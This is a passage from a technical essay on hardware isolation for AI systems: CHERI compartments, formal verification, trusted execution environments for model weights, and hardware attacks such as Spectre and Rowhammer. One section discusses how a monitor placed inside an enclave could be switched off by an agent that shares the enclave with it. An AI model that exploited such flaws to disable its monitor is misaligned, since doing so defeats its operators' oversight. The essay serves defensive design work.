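Therefore, if no reachable capability allows writing to an address, the program cannot change what is stored there. This guarantee resembles authority confinement and integrity in seL4, and it holds for arbitrary machine code. But the theorem limits the program only to what it could already reach. If someone leaves a capability for the secret key in memory that the program can load from, the program can read the key without breaking any rule.

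The two uses of CHERI therefore rest on different assumptions. The buffer example depends on the compiler and the memory allocator giving the pointer narrow bounds. An attacker who writes machine code directly can ignore the compiler, but is still limited by the capabilities the code was given at the start.

### Compartments in one address space

A developer could use this to repair the gateway by splitting it into a parser, which interprets the agent's requests, and a sender, which holds the secret key. Both stay in one program with one set of page tables. The parser needs to call the sender without gaining access to the key, and CHERI's sealed capabilities allow this. A program cannot change a sealed capability or use it to access memory, but can invoke it to transfer control to the compartment the capability belongs to.

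1. At startup, trusted code gives the parser capabilities for its own memory and a sealed pair for the sender, one for the sender's code and one for its data. Both carry the same object type.
2. The parser cannot unseal the pair, because this requires a separate capability with authority over that object type, and the startup code did not provide one.
3. When a request is ready, the parser puts a capability for the request buffer in a register and invokes the pair. The processor checks that both are tagged and sealed, that their object types match, and that the first allows running code while the second does not.
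4. In a single step, the processor unseals both and jumps to the address in the code capability.
5. The sender copies the request, checks its destination, adds the key and sends it. It then returns control to the parser.

An attacker who takes over the parser can still call the sender, but only at the entry point the developer chose, so the attacker cannot jump past the check on the destination.

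The code at the boundary needs care because, according to Nienhuis and colleagues' specification, invoking a pair leaves nearly all the other registers unchanged. If the sender returned with a capability for the key still in a register, the parser would gain that capability. The monotonicity theorem does not rule this out, because it covers execution only up to the switch between compartments.

Separate processes could also protect the key, but switching between them goes through the kernel, and they can share memory only in whole pages. With CHERI, a call between compartments can be little more than a jump, and one compartment can share a single buffer by passing a pointer to it. Chisnall argues in *Adopting Memory-Safety and Fine-Grained Compartmentalisation with CHERI* that compartments can replace slow calls between processes. Developers could then add many more barriers, such as one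 around each library that decodes images.

CHERI also has separate permissions for loading or storing data and for loading or storing capabilities. Two compartments can therefore exchange data through shared memory without being able to pass rights to each other, much as two seL4 components can exchange messages without the Grant right. Older code that uses plain numbers as pointers can run inside a compartment. The processor checks all its accesses against one default capability, so the code cannot access memory outside the compartment, but its parts are not isolated from each other.

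Page tables remain necessary. The addresses in a capability are virtual, so software that controls the page tables could make a valid capability point to different physical memory. Bauereiss and colleagues assume that address translation stays fixed, so someone has to trust or verify the software that manages it.

### Pointers to memory that a program has freed

When a program frees a buffer it no longer needs, the allocator can give that memory to another part of the program. A use-after-free bug occurs when the program keeps using the old pointer. Suppose the parser frees its 64-byte buffer, and the sender then receives the same 64 bytes and stores the key there. The parser's old capability still has its tag, bounds that cover those bytes and permission to load, so the processor lets the parser read the key.

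Bounds provide *spatial* safety: they keep a pointer within its region of memory. Preventing use-after-free takes *temporal* safety, which requires revoking the old capabilities before the memory is reused. In seL4, the kernel can find every copy of a capability in its derivation tree. CHERI has no such tree, and a program can copy a capability anywhere it is allowed to store one, so software has to search for the copies.

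The tags make that search reliable. On an ordinary processor, a 64-bit value in memory could be an address or just a large number, but on a CHERI processor, only a tagged value can be a usable pointer. A typical scheme has three steps:

1. The allocator sets freed memory aside instead of reusing it immediately.
2. Once enough has accumulated, a sweep goes through the program's registers and memory and clears the tag of every capability that points to it.
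3. The allocator makes the memory available again.

Until the sweep, an old pointer still works, but it reaches only memory that has not yet been reallocated. Morello's page tables can record where programs have stored capabilities, which helps the sweep skip pages that contain none. This method uses extra memory and time. Programs with their own memory allocators also need changes, because a sweep helps only if it has a record of which memory has been freed.

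### Proofs about two instruction sets

An instruction-set specification defines what each instruction does, but not how the circuits do it. Errors in it are especially serious for CHERI, because every chip that follows the specification would have the same hole. Two teams, with some members in common, used Isabelle to prove that such specifications contain no hole of this kind:

| | CHERI-MIPS | Morello |
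|---|---|---|
| Specification | About 7,000 lines | 62,000 lines |
| Instructions | About 180 | 409 |
| Main results | Reachable capabilities never grow; a correctly set up compartment stays isolated until it gives up control | Reachable capabilities never grow |
| Effort | About 3 person-years | About 2 person-years, after nearly as much preparation |
| Time to check the proof | 25 minutes | 3 hours 23 minutes |

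CHERI-MIPS was the project's early research design, and Morello extends the commercial Arm instruction set. To cope with the larger specification, Bauereiss and colleagues reduced the problem to four properties of a single instruction:

- Any valid capability it writes to a register must be derivable from those available to it, except when control passes to another compartment or an exception handler.
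- The same holds for any capability it stores in memory, with no exceptions.
- It may use privileged registers only with the right permission, apart from the processor's own use of them when it raises an exception.
- Every access to memory must have a capability that authorizes it, apart from the processor's own lookups in the page tables.

If each instruction satisfies these conditions, no instruction can add to the reachable set, and the theorem follows by induction for programs of any length. Automatic tools handled the proofs for most instructions, and the team could keep the overall proof up to date with Arm's weekly revisions of the specification.

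Both proofs revealed dangerous errors. In CHERI-MIPS, some older store instructions could write one byte beyond the permitted region, and the instruction that invokes sealed pairs exposed an unsealed code capability to the caller. In the Morello specification, one instruction filled memory with zeros without checking for a capability. Arm fixed the problems that Bauereiss and colleagues reported. Nienhuis and colleagues point out that CHERI-MIPS was already fairly mature when they began, so ordinary review and testing had missed the errors they found.

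The CHERI-MIPS isolation theorem establishes limits on what a compartment can change and where it can jump when it gives up control. A separate result shows that every load requires a capability. Neither result establishes noninterference. Nienhuis and colleagues note that the specification leaves some choices to the manufacturer, and that a malicious chip could leak information through those choices while still following the specification. The proofs also don't cover timing, and they apply only to a single core.

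The Morello proof also assumes that no external debugger is active and that two experimental instructions, which can set the tag on any bits, are disabled. Removing the system-register permission disables those instructions, so ordinary programs need not have them, but privileged code might. The proof also relies on an unverified translation of Arm's specification into Isabelle. The team tested the translation against Arm's suite of more than 25,000 tests, and 98.1 percent of the results matched the baseline. They attribute most mismatches to features that the specification leaves out, and found none that affected monotonicity.

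More recently, *Morello-Cerise* (2025) proves that software components on Morello can be securely encapsulated, which is closer to what the gateway needs than monotonicity alone. Other work covers processor designs rather than the instruction set. Gao and Melham, in *End-to-End Formal Verification of a RISC-V Processor Extended with Capability Pointers*, describe their work as the first extensive verification of a CHERI processor. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025) verifies the circuit design of a small commercial-style core. *SCHERI* (2026) proves a security property for a CHERI design that executes instructions speculatively, a source of leaks that a later section covers.

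Judging by the published proofs, nobody has verified Morello's circuit design, and Bauereiss and colleagues call the task extremely challenging. Such a proof would still not cover manufacturing faults or physical tampering, and neither do the seL4 proofs.

### Microsoft's past vulnerabilities

Proofs that CHERI enforces its rules don't measure how many real attacks those rules would stop. In *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA*, Joly, ElSherei and Amar (2020) of the Microsoft Security Response Center assessed all the memory-safety vulnerabilities reported to Microsoft in 2019. They concluded that CHERI, combined with other defenses, would have reliably stopped at least two thirds of them.

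According to Gao and Melham, Microsoft estimates CHERI's automatic protection at 31 percent, rising to 67 percent with more advanced features. MSRC's *An Armful of CHERIs* (2022) puts spatial safety plus existing defenses at around 43 percent, and says that temporal safety for the heap would raise this to almost 70 percent. Much of the benefit therefore depends on revocation, which the instruction set supports but does not perform.

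That part also has the weakest evidence. In a presentation, Arm engineer Grisenthwaite (2022) notes that Microsoft examined concrete vulnerabilities for spatial safety but analyzed temporal safety only in the abstract. Microsoft counted a vulnerability as stopped if it would no longer have required a security update. A vulnerability that crashes a program instead of leaking data could meet this standard, although an attacker could still use it to shut the program down.

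CHERI and the other defenses would stop two thirds of memory-safety bugs. If those make up about 70 percent of all bugs, as Bauereiss and colleagues report, the defenses would stop roughly 47 percent of all bugs. Joly and colleagues also wrote working exploits for software on an emulated CHERI system and concluded that it needed better protection against temporal bugs and code that treats one type of data as another.

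UKRI, the British government's research funder, paid for much of the work on Morello. UKRI (2025) says that recompiling code for CHERI "would enable mitigation of 100%" of historically reported memory-safety vulnerabilities, but the same passage then gives a range of 70 to 100 percent, depending on the software. The range is more believable than the 100 percent figure, but it is still higher than Microsoft's, and UKRI has a stake in the program's success. Shaw (2026), in *A new analysis of CVE vulnerabilities*, concludes from recent attack trends that more temporal protection is still needed, even though his employer, Codasip, sells CHERI processors.

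### The cost of porting and running software

CHERI's main advantage over a full proof is that it works with existing software. Bauereiss and colleagues report that porting the FreeBSD operating system required changing 0.18 percent of the lines in its kernel and 0.04 percent of the rest. For a collection of open-source desktop software, the figure was 0.026 percent.

Most changes involve code that treats pointers as ordinary numbers, for instance by storing one in an integer and converting it back later. Even if only a small percentage of lines must change, finding them can take a lot of work. The figures cover porting to memory-safe pointers but not designing how to split a program into compartments.

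How much extra memory CHERI uses depends on the program. A list in which each item holds an 8-byte number and an 8-byte pointer uses 16 bytes per item. With CHERI, the pointer takes 16 bytes and must start at an address that is a multiple of 16, so each item grows to 32 bytes. A page of text contains no pointers, so it does not grow. The tags add one bit for every 128 bits of memory, or about 0.8 percent.

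Larger pointers also slow programs down, because fewer of them fit in the processor's caches, and sweeps for freed memory take extra time. *CHERI Performance Enhancement for a Bytecode Interpreter* (2023) says that Arm's Morello prototype can provide "useful performance forecasts" but may have minor anomalies. Arm built Morello by extending an existing processor, and a chip designed around capabilities from the start could perform differently. Engineers are also still tuning other designs. Woodruff (2026), in *CVA6 CHERI Performance*, describes adding a faster cache to an open-source CHERI processor and letting it start two instructions at once. Any single figure for the slowdown would therefore apply only to the chip, compiler and kind of program tested.

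### Standards and chips in 2026

Arm made a limited number of Morello boards, each with four processor cores, so that companies and universities could experiment with them. Morello was never a commercial product, but two newer lines of development are closer to ordinary use.

The first is RISC-V, an open instruction set that any company can implement. RISC-V International, which maintains it, has defined a version named RVY that all CHERI processors for RISC-V must support, so compiler and operating system developers can write for one design instead of a different one from each company. In May 2026, LLVM's *[RISC-V][MC] Introduce initial support for RVY (CHERI)* (2026) added basic support to a widely used compiler, but the specification was still a draft, version 0.9.8.2.

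CHERIoT is a smaller design for microcontrollers, the simple chips in appliances and sensors. It grew out of work at Microsoft. MSRC's *What's the smallest variety of CHERI?* (2022) describes efforts to fit CHERI into chips with tens to hundreds of kilobytes of memory. Unlike the larger designs, CHERIoT has built-in support for temporal safety. CHERI Alliance's *CHERIoT 1.0 Specification Released* lists two independent processor designs, Ibex and Kudu, and says version 2.0 should follow the RISC-V standard.

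Companies are starting to bring these designs to market:

- SCI Semiconductor raised £5 million in September 2026 to scale up production of its ICENI chip, according to Today's Startup News' *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M as Its Memory-Safe Chip Goes From Concept to* (2026).
- Codasip licenses CHERI processor designs to other chipmakers and, as Cox (2026), in *Codasip Shifts Focus to Cyber-Resilient SoCs, Divests Low-End RISC-V Business*, reports, is selling its low-end processor business to concentrate on secure chips.
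- OpenTitan (2026), an open-source project for security chips, plans optional CHERIoT support in Earl Grey 2. The previous Earl Grey chip ships in Chromebooks.

These are mostly small chips or designs offered for licence. An operator who wants to run an AI agent's Linux tools inside CHERI compartments needs a server processor, but the closest thing to one, Morello, exists only as a research board.

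Operating systems are also moving to CHERI. Wind River had already ported its Helix hypervisor to Morello, along with VxWorks, the operating system on the HACMS helicopter's flight computer. Oliver (2026) reports in *Wind River Joins the CHERI Alliance* that the company is now porting both to RISC-V.

CHERI would complement seL4's existing barrier, because the kernel could separate the gateway from the agent while capabilities separated the parser from the sender. But none of seL4's verified configurations runs on a CHERI processor. The kernel would have to save longer registers, along with their tags, whenever it switched programs, and mistakes in handling registers have already caused one defect in a verified version. A port would need new proofs covering these changes to have the same guarantees.

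*Rigorous Hardware-Software Codesign for Secure Compartmentalization on Embedded Devices* (Vijayaraghavan, 2025) proposes a complete system of this kind on a much smaller scale, with a formally verified operating system running on a formally verified CHERIoT processor. Such a microcontroller could not run an agent's browser or compiler, but it might run a gateway that holds a key and approves requests.

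### Errors that valid pointers cannot prevent

CHERI checks whether a program may access a piece of memory, not whether the access makes sense. In an earlier example, the gateway approved "payments-backup" because the name began with "payments". Every pointer in that comparison would be valid, so a CHERI processor would run the faulty code without raising an exception. It also would not stop an agent from using its legitimate access to delete the wrong files.

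The protection compartments provide also depends on where the developer puts the boundaries. If the parser and the sender share a compartment, an attacker who takes over the parser can still use the key. If they are separate but the sender accepts any destination, the attacker does not need the key, because the sender will attach it to any request from the parser. Splitting a program into smaller compartments gives each one fewer rights but creates more calls between them, which someone has to check.

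CHERI's lack of coverage for accelerators is a larger gap for AI systems. Morello, the CHERIoT cores and Woodruff's processor are general-purpose processors, and the proofs cover only the instructions that such processors execute. A graphics processor runs its own instructions and reaches the host's memory by DMA, so capabilities on the host do not limit what it reads, and an IOMMU is still needed. CHERI could isolate parts of the host's driver and serving program, which contain a lot of code that handles untrusted input, but the model's weights would be in the accelerator's memory, outside that protection.

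## Trusted execution environments and which side they protect

Whoever runs a computer can normally read everything in its memory, so an AI company that rents servers or installs its model on a customer's machines has to trust someone else with the weights. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to remove that need. The processor shields a region of the computer from the operating system and the operator, and it signs a statement, called an attestation, about which code is running there.

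A TEE resembles a weapon's exclusion region in that both have hardware barriers around a small volume, with few openings. The exclusion region only has to keep energy out, because the parts inside are inert until energy arrives. But an AI agent inside a TEE is already running, and the danger is what it sends out.

### From launch to the release of a key

Suppose a company wants to run its model on a server whose owner it does not trust. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by a security company and an AI company, describes how to do this:

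1. The company encrypts the weights and puts them in ordinary cloud storage. A key management service holds the key.
2. The host loads a program that can receive and run a model. The program contains no secrets, because the host can read its code.
3. The hardware measures the program by computing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the code changes.
4. The hardware closes the region to the host and turns off debugging tools. Most designs also encrypt the region's data in main memory.
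5. The program creates a fresh pair of cryptographic keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs an attestation that contains the measurement and the public key.
6. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurement with those it has approved. If they match, it encrypts the key for the weights with the program's public key and sends it back.
7. The program uses its private key to recover the key for the weights, and decrypts them inside the region.

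The host carries all these messages but cannot use them. If it substituted its own public key in step 6, the hardware's signature would no longer match. It could reuse an old attestation, so the verifier normally sends a random number that the new attestation must include. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves*, a security company's guide for developers, recommends checking the timestamp as well.

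The measurement has to cover where the code sits in memory as well as what it contains. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Design and Verification of the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture*, describe how Arm's design does this. The hypervisor builds the guest one page at a time, and the hash covers each page's address and contents. In simplified form, if page k has address aₖ and contents dₖ, and H is the hash function, the measurement grows as

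mₖ₊₁ = H(mₖ, aₖ, dₖ).

A host that moved an approved page to a different address would get a different result. Once the guest starts, the measurement is final.

Releasing the decryption key works somewhat like a strong link, because the encrypted weights are useless until the key service receives one specific pattern. An attacker who knows the approved measurement still can't forge an attestation without the hardware's secret signing key.

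An attestation identifies code but does not show that the code is safe. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want each party to be able to read the source code and build the program independently, to check that it is identical to the one in use. The key service must also stop accepting old versions of the program. Otherwise an attacker could launch one with a known flaw, obtain the key with a genuine attestation and exploit the flaw.

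The key service can also be the easiest target. In one of Pattern Labs and Anthropic's examples, an attacker takes over the model owner's administrator account at the cloud provider and edits the rule controlling who may decrypt the weights, without attacking the TEE.

### What each system trusts

The main products differ in how much they enclose and whom their users must still trust. The descriptions below of the Intel, AMD and Arm systems come from Li and colleagues, and the description of Nitro Enclaves comes from Trail of Bits.

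| System | What it encloses | Trusted computing base, besides the processor | Outside the trusted computing base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one program, called an enclave | Intel's microcode and firmware; the enclave's code | The rest of the program, the operating system and the hypervisor |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | A security coprocessor and its firmware; the guest's operating system and programs | The hypervisor and the host's operating system |
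| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | The TDX module, which manages the guest's second-stage tables; the guest's operating system and programs | The hypervisor and the host's operating system |
| Arm CCA | A virtual machine, called a Realm | Two pieces of firmware; the guest's operating system and programs | The hypervisor and the host's operating system |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A virtual machine that takes its memory and cores from a customer's existing one | AWS's hypervisor and hardware; the enclave's Linux system and programs | The customer's existing virtual machine, including its kernel |
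| NVIDIA confidential GPUs | A graphics processor | The GPU and its firmware; the driver and serving program in a TEE on the main processor | The hypervisor and the host's operating system |

SGX can have the smallest trusted computing base, but developers have to split a program in two to use it, and the enclave cannot make system calls. SEV-SNP, TDX and CCA protect a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine, which can run existing software but adds the guest's kernel to the trusted computing base. If the guest runs Linux, an attacker who finds a flaw in that kernel may be able to read the weights from inside the protected region.

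SEV, AMD's first version of its technology for protecting virtual machines, encrypted their memory but did not stop the hypervisor from tampering with it, and researchers used this to steal data. SEV-SNP adds a table of each page's owner, which the hardware checks.

Nitro Enclaves protect data from the customer's own administrators and from anyone who breaks into the customer's existing virtual machine, but the customer still has to trust AWS's hypervisor.

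A large AI model also needs accelerators. According to Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU to support confidential computing. The main processor still needs its own TEE, because the serving program there handles users' text and the weights before they reach the GPU. Hazy Research describe data on the GPU as encrypted, whereas Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that such accelerators decrypt data and keep it in private memory. Either way, the hardware blocks the host's access to the data, so the difference matters mainly if an attacker can probe the memory chips. The largest models run on many accelerators, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design does not cover the security of the connections between those accelerators.

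### Malware inside an enclave

*Practical Enclave Malware with Intel SGX* (Schwarz, Weiser and Gruss, 2019) points out that Intel's threat model treats everything outside an enclave as hostile and the enclave itself as fully trusted. The hardware is built on the same assumption. An enclave occupies part of an ordinary program's memory. This host program cannot read the enclave's memory, but the enclave can access all of the host program's memory.

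Schwarz and colleagues built a malicious SGX enclave that could do whatever its host program could, such as stealing documents or sending email in the user's name. Many researchers had thought such an enclave was harmless, since an enclave cannot make system calls and has to rely on its host program to open a file or send data. The malicious enclave got around this limit by manipulating the host program's memory until the program acted on its behalf. In their threat model, the host program was honest, had no bugs of its own and used standard defenses. The attack did not depend on a faulty chip either, because SGX was never designed to protect the host program.

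SGX also made the malware harder to find, because antivirus software cannot look inside an enclave. Intel approved developers' signing keys but did not inspect each enclave. A malicious enclave could start as a harmless loader and fetch its real code later in encrypted form, so the measurement would cover only the loader.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend the same structure for legitimate reasons. Their program is a generic loader that receives the weights after it starts, so one audited program can run many models. The loader's measurement alone does not show which model it has loaded or how that model will behave.

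### Why a confidential guest still needs a sound hypervisor

Confidential virtual machines have a similar asymmetry. Arm's processors divide memory into several "worlds" and check every access against a table of which world owns each page. Two of the worlds matter here:

| Software making the access | Normal memory | Realm memory |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor and ordinary programs | Allowed | Blocked |
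| Realm | Allowed | Allowed |

If this check were the only barrier, a Realm could read and overwrite the hypervisor. The Realm's second-stage tables prevent this. Firmware called the Realm Management Monitor (RMM) maintains these tables. Addresses in the Realm's protected range map to its private pages. Other addresses can map to normal pages that the hypervisor shares, for example to exchange network data.

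Suppose an operator runs an AI agent in a Realm, and a bug makes the hypervisor share a page of its own code with that Realm. RMM will map the page, and the agent can then alter the hypervisor. RMM allows this because it is designed to protect the guest from the hypervisor, and sharing this page does not expose the guest's data.

An attack can also succeed when the hypervisor shares only the pages it should. The guest uses these pages to send requests to its virtual disk and network card, and the hypervisor or a helper program has to interpret them. If the code that interprets the requests has a memory-safety bug, a malformed request can exploit it. Encrypting the guest's private memory does not prevent this, because the request travels through the shared pages.

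The hypervisor is therefore outside the trusted computing base for the guest's owner, who wants secrecy, but inside it for an operator who wants to contain the guest.

Nitro Enclaves are better suited to containment, because AWS's hypervisor isolates the enclave and the customer's existing virtual machine from each other. An enclave has no network connection or permanent storage by default, only a local connection to that virtual machine, which can forward traffic to approved services. But someone has to write the list of approved services, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic count an overly permissive list among the risks.

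All these designs let the operator stop the guest. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* notes that the platform operator can turn off the machine, block its network or refuse to launch it. Arm's hypervisor can also stop running a Realm or take back its memory at any time. The operator can stop a guest without seeing inside it, but as with revocation in seL4, someone has to notice the problem first.

### The verified firmware of Arm CCA

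According to Li and colleagues at Columbia University and Arm, SGX, SEV-SNP and TDX all relied in 2022 on complex microcode and firmware that had not been formally verified. Arm kept its new hardware simple and moved the complicated decisions into firmware, which the team then verified. The hardware checks every access, and the verified firmware sets the rules that the hardware enforces.

Suppose the hypervisor wants to give a page of memory to a Realm:

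1. The hypervisor asks RMM to accept the page.
2. RMM checks in its own records that the page is not already in use for Realms, then asks a second piece of firmware, the EL3 Monitor, to move it.
3. The EL3 Monitor checks that the page belongs to the normal world and changes its entry in the hardware's table. From then on, the processor blocks the hypervisor from the page, and the same check stops devices that use DMA.
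4. RMM updates its records and, on a further request, adds the page to the Realm's second-stage tables.

When the hypervisor takes the page back, RMM first fills it with zeros. If the Realm then tries to use the missing page, it stops running, so it never reads the zeros as its own data.

This freedom to reclaim memory ruled out the kind of noninterference proof used for seL4 and SeKVM, because a Realm can notice that a page is gone. Li and colleagues instead compared the real machine with an imaginary one in which every Realm has its own separate memory and registers. If Realm r's tables map its private address i to physical page h, the proof requires

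real memory at h = Realm r's separate memory at i,

and no two private addresses may lead to the same h. Li and colleagues assumed that this match holds when the machine starts and proved that every later step preserves it. Since nobody else can reach r's separate memory in the imaginary machine, nobody else can read or change its private pages in the real one. Six rules cover the exceptions, such as data that a Realm shares deliberately.

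Readers can learn what the theorem guarantees from the description of the imaginary machine alone, which is about 200 lines long, much shorter than the specification seL4's users have to study. The proof covers about 4,300 lines of firmware, except for roughly 600 lines of start-up code, and leaves out a cryptographic library. Like SeKVM's proof, it covers assembly code.

This uncovered a bug in which the firmware failed to clear some registers before returning to the hypervisor, which could have exposed a Realm's data. The team found it by checking how C and assembly code call each other. Another bug let the hypervisor prepare two pages for the same private address and swap them, so a Realm's data could change without the Realm's involvement.

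The proof applies to an early prototype, which the team ran on a software model because no CCA chips existed yet. On a development board that imitated the extra work, most applications ran less than 8 percent slower than with ordinary KVM, and the worst case was 18 percent slower. According to Columbia Engineering's *New computing architecture protects sensitive private data*, the proofs need adapting whenever the firmware changes. Anyone can check the original proofs in VeriGu's code repository, *Design and Verification of the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture*. The threat model excludes physical access and side channels.

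The main theorem protects Realms from everything outside them, but one step of the proof also helps with containment. Li and colleagues showed that a Realm's page tables map only its private pages and normal pages, so a hostile guest cannot reach the firmware's memory or another Realm's private data. Showing that the hypervisor's own memory is protected would take a second proof, about the hypervisor, and none of seL4's verified configurations covers this kind of machine.

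### Ryoan, a design that works in both directions

*Ryoan* (Hunt, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) addresses a problem in which a user and an online service don't trust each other. The user wants the service to analyze private health data, but trusts neither the service's code nor the machine it runs on. An enclave would keep the machine's operator out, but the service's code inside it could still leak the data.

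Ryoan therefore runs the service's code, called a module, in a Native Client sandbox inside an SGX enclave. The enclave keeps out the operating system, and the sandbox confines the module. The sandbox inspects the module's instructions before running them and restricts the module to its own memory. The user checks an attestation for the sandbox, and the sandbox checks the module's signature.

The sandbox then controls everything the module could use to send information out:

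- Before it receives private data, the module can read files and use the network to prepare itself. Afterwards, it loses all access to the operating system and works with files held in the enclave's memory.
- The length of its output must be a fixed function of the length of its input. Ryoan pads or cuts the output to fit, so the module cannot encode a secret in how much it sends.
- The module processes each input once. Ryoan then erases everything the module has learned by restoring its memory to an earlier copy.

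The module can still leak data through its running time. If Ryoan rounds that time up to one of n fixed values, each request can leak at most log₂ n bits, or 3 bits with eight values. A module that remembered earlier requests could leak 300 bits across a hundred requests, more than enough for a password, so erasing its memory matters. Ryoan does not address leaks through caches, page faults or other hardware channels.

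Hunt and colleagues tested Ryoan on four services. It increased running time by 27 percent for image recognition, 48 percent for email filtering, 91 percent for translation and 419 percent for health analysis, where the computation was so small that overhead made up most of the running time. These figures combine measurements with estimates because the chips that Ryoan needed did not exist yet.

An AI agent would be hard to run in Ryoan because it usually has to remember earlier steps, use the network while handling private data and run code it has just written, and Ryoan allows none of these. The design suits a single call to a model better. The user would send a prompt, the model would return an answer of fixed length, and the sandbox would erase everything else. But the prototype did not support accelerators.

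### A model its host cannot watch

The encryption that stops a thief from reading a model's weights also stops the host's operator from observing the model while it runs. The operator cannot search a confidential virtual machine's memory for signs of an attack or pause the machine to inspect a program. The operator sees only how much memory and processor time the machine uses, when it sends data, and the contents of anything it sends unencrypted.

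The same applies to users' requests. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* counts it as an advantage that neither the provider nor a court with a subpoena can access them. But a provider that screens requests for attempts to build a weapon would also lose access to them.

One solution is to put the monitoring inside the TEE. In NVIDIA's model, the parties agree in advance on the approved software, the allowed network routes and the rules for logging, and make release of the key to the weights conditional on those terms. The key service could then withhold the key from any program without the agreed monitor, so nobody could run the model unmonitored unless they had another copy of the weights.

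However, the monitor needs protection from the model's own activity. Trail of Bits advises treating a Nitro Enclave as a single trust zone, so if one component is compromised, the whole enclave should be considered compromised. If an agent ran its tools in the same enclave as the monitor, a flaw in either could let the agent switch the monitor off. It would be safer to run the tools in a separate virtual machine that the operator can inspect, and to encrypt only the part that holds the weights. Because the weights act only through the tools, hiding the weights reduces the operator's oversight less than hiding the tools would.

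### Guarding weights and proving which model runs

TEEs are best suited to protecting weights, because the threat comes from outside. A RAND report cited by Pattern Labs and Anthropic strongly recommends confidential computing, where available, for models that leading state-sponsored hackers might try to steal. It requires protection against physical attacks, a key generated and kept inside the TEE, and audited code that uses the weights only to run the model.

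Current products may not meet the first of these conditions. NVIDIA states that its design does not protect against physical attacks, side channels, or flaws in the program that runs the model. A company that installs its model on a customer's premises is more exposed to physical attacks, since the customer has physical access to the machine.

AI companies have nevertheless begun to adopt the technology:

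- Cohere offers a service called Model Vault Encrypted. Cohere's *Security Model* gives its goal as keeping users' prompts and the model's answers from everyone involved in running the service, including Cohere. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, it runs in a confidential virtual machine and uses Intel's attestation service.
- Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents its work with Pattern Labs as a way to improve the security of its model weights and users' data. The 2025 paper describes a design and its risks but does not report a system in service.
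- NVIDIA has published a reference architecture for running a model on a customer's own hardware while the model's developer keeps control of the weights.

Attestation could also let a company prove to a customer or regulator which model and safeguards it is running. With a generic loader, the model and safeguards have to be measured separately. According to Trail of Bits, a program in a Nitro Enclave can add measurements to spare registers and then lock them, and attestations include the locked values. An audited loader could hash the weights and the safety filter separately, record both hashes and lock the registers before answering any requests. A regulator who had tested that model could then compare the values with those of the version tested.

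The attestation would show the regulator that this enclave loaded the tested weights and filter, but not whether the filter works or whether the company is running an unfiltered copy of the model elsewhere.

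## When hardware does not behave as the guarantees assume

Every guarantee in the previous sections depends on the chip doing what its manual describes. Heiser writes that if the hardware is faulty, or if someone can make it misbehave, "all bets are off" for seL4. The same is true of verified hypervisors, CHERI compartments and trusted execution environments (TEEs). Most of the attacks below break one of four assumptions: that cancelled instructions leave no trace, that memory keeps its contents, that nobody can watch the wires between processor and memory, and that the processor's own logic is correct.

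### Cancelled instructions

A processor can execute hundreds of instructions in the time it takes to fetch one value from main memory. To avoid waiting, it predicts what the program will do next and runs ahead, a technique called speculative execution. If the prediction was wrong, the processor cancels those instructions and restores the registers and memory, but it does not restore the caches. A cancelled instruction may have used a secret to choose which memory location to load. The contents of that location stay in the cache, so the next access to it is faster, and an attacker who times accesses can work out the secret. seL4's noninterference theorem does not rule this out, because its model leaves out the cache.

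Researchers disclosed the first two attacks of this kind, Meltdown and Spectre, in January 2018. Both require only the ability to run an ordinary program. Meltdown affected most Intel processors of the time and a few others. It let a program read the kernel's memory, because the processor passed the data to later instructions before it acted on the permission check. Operating systems responded by removing nearly all kernel memory from the page tables while a program runs, and Intel corrected the fault in later chips. The developers of seL4 had to make a similar change to its Intel version, although the kernel's code had no bug.

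Spectre affects almost every fast processor from Intel, AMD and Arm. The attacker makes the processor predict wrongly while it is running a victim program, so the victim's own cancelled instructions leak its memory. Manufacturers and compiler developers have added ways to block speculation at dangerous points, but turning it off altogether would slow processors too much.

Foreshadow, disclosed in August 2018, extracted data from Intel's SGX enclaves, including the keys that sign attestations. Related variants let a guest virtual machine read data belonging to the hypervisor or another guest if that data was in the core's level 1 cache. This could happen even when the second-stage page tables were correct, because the processor skipped them while speculating. Intel issued new microcode, and hypervisors began clearing the level 1 cache before running a guest.

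Similar flaws keep appearing. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists Downfall, a 2023 attack on SGX. AMD disclosed a group of flaws called Transient Scheduler Attacks in July 2025.

### Memory that changes without a write

A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge and has to refresh the charges many times a second. Accessing one row of cells very frequently can drain charge from neighboring rows between refreshes and flip bits there, an effect called Rowhammer. The attacker never writes to the data that changes, so page tables do not prevent it. A flip in a page table can give a program access to memory it should not have. In a stored CHERI capability, a flip could widen the bounds without clearing the tag, because no instruction wrote to the capability.

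Researchers have used Rowhammer attacks, which flip bits in memory, against the main memory of ordinary computers for more than a decade. *GPUHammer* (2025), from a University of Toronto group, reported eight flipped bits on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation graphics processor, and none on an A100 or an RTX 3080. Those flips were enough to reduce an AI model's accuracy. NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error correction, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*.

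In April 2026, two other teams presented GDDRHammer and GeForge, which use flipped bits in a graphics card's memory to take over the host computer. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) notes that both require the IOMMU to be off, which is the default in BIOS settings. BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer* reports that the Toronto group's next attack, GPUBreach, works with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU limits which memory the card can reach, but the host's driver still has to process whatever the card writes there. The group told NVIDIA about GPUBreach in November 2025. According to CyberInsider's *New GPUBreach attack achieves root access via memory corruption*, Google paid a bug bounty and NVIDIA said it might update its earlier advisory.

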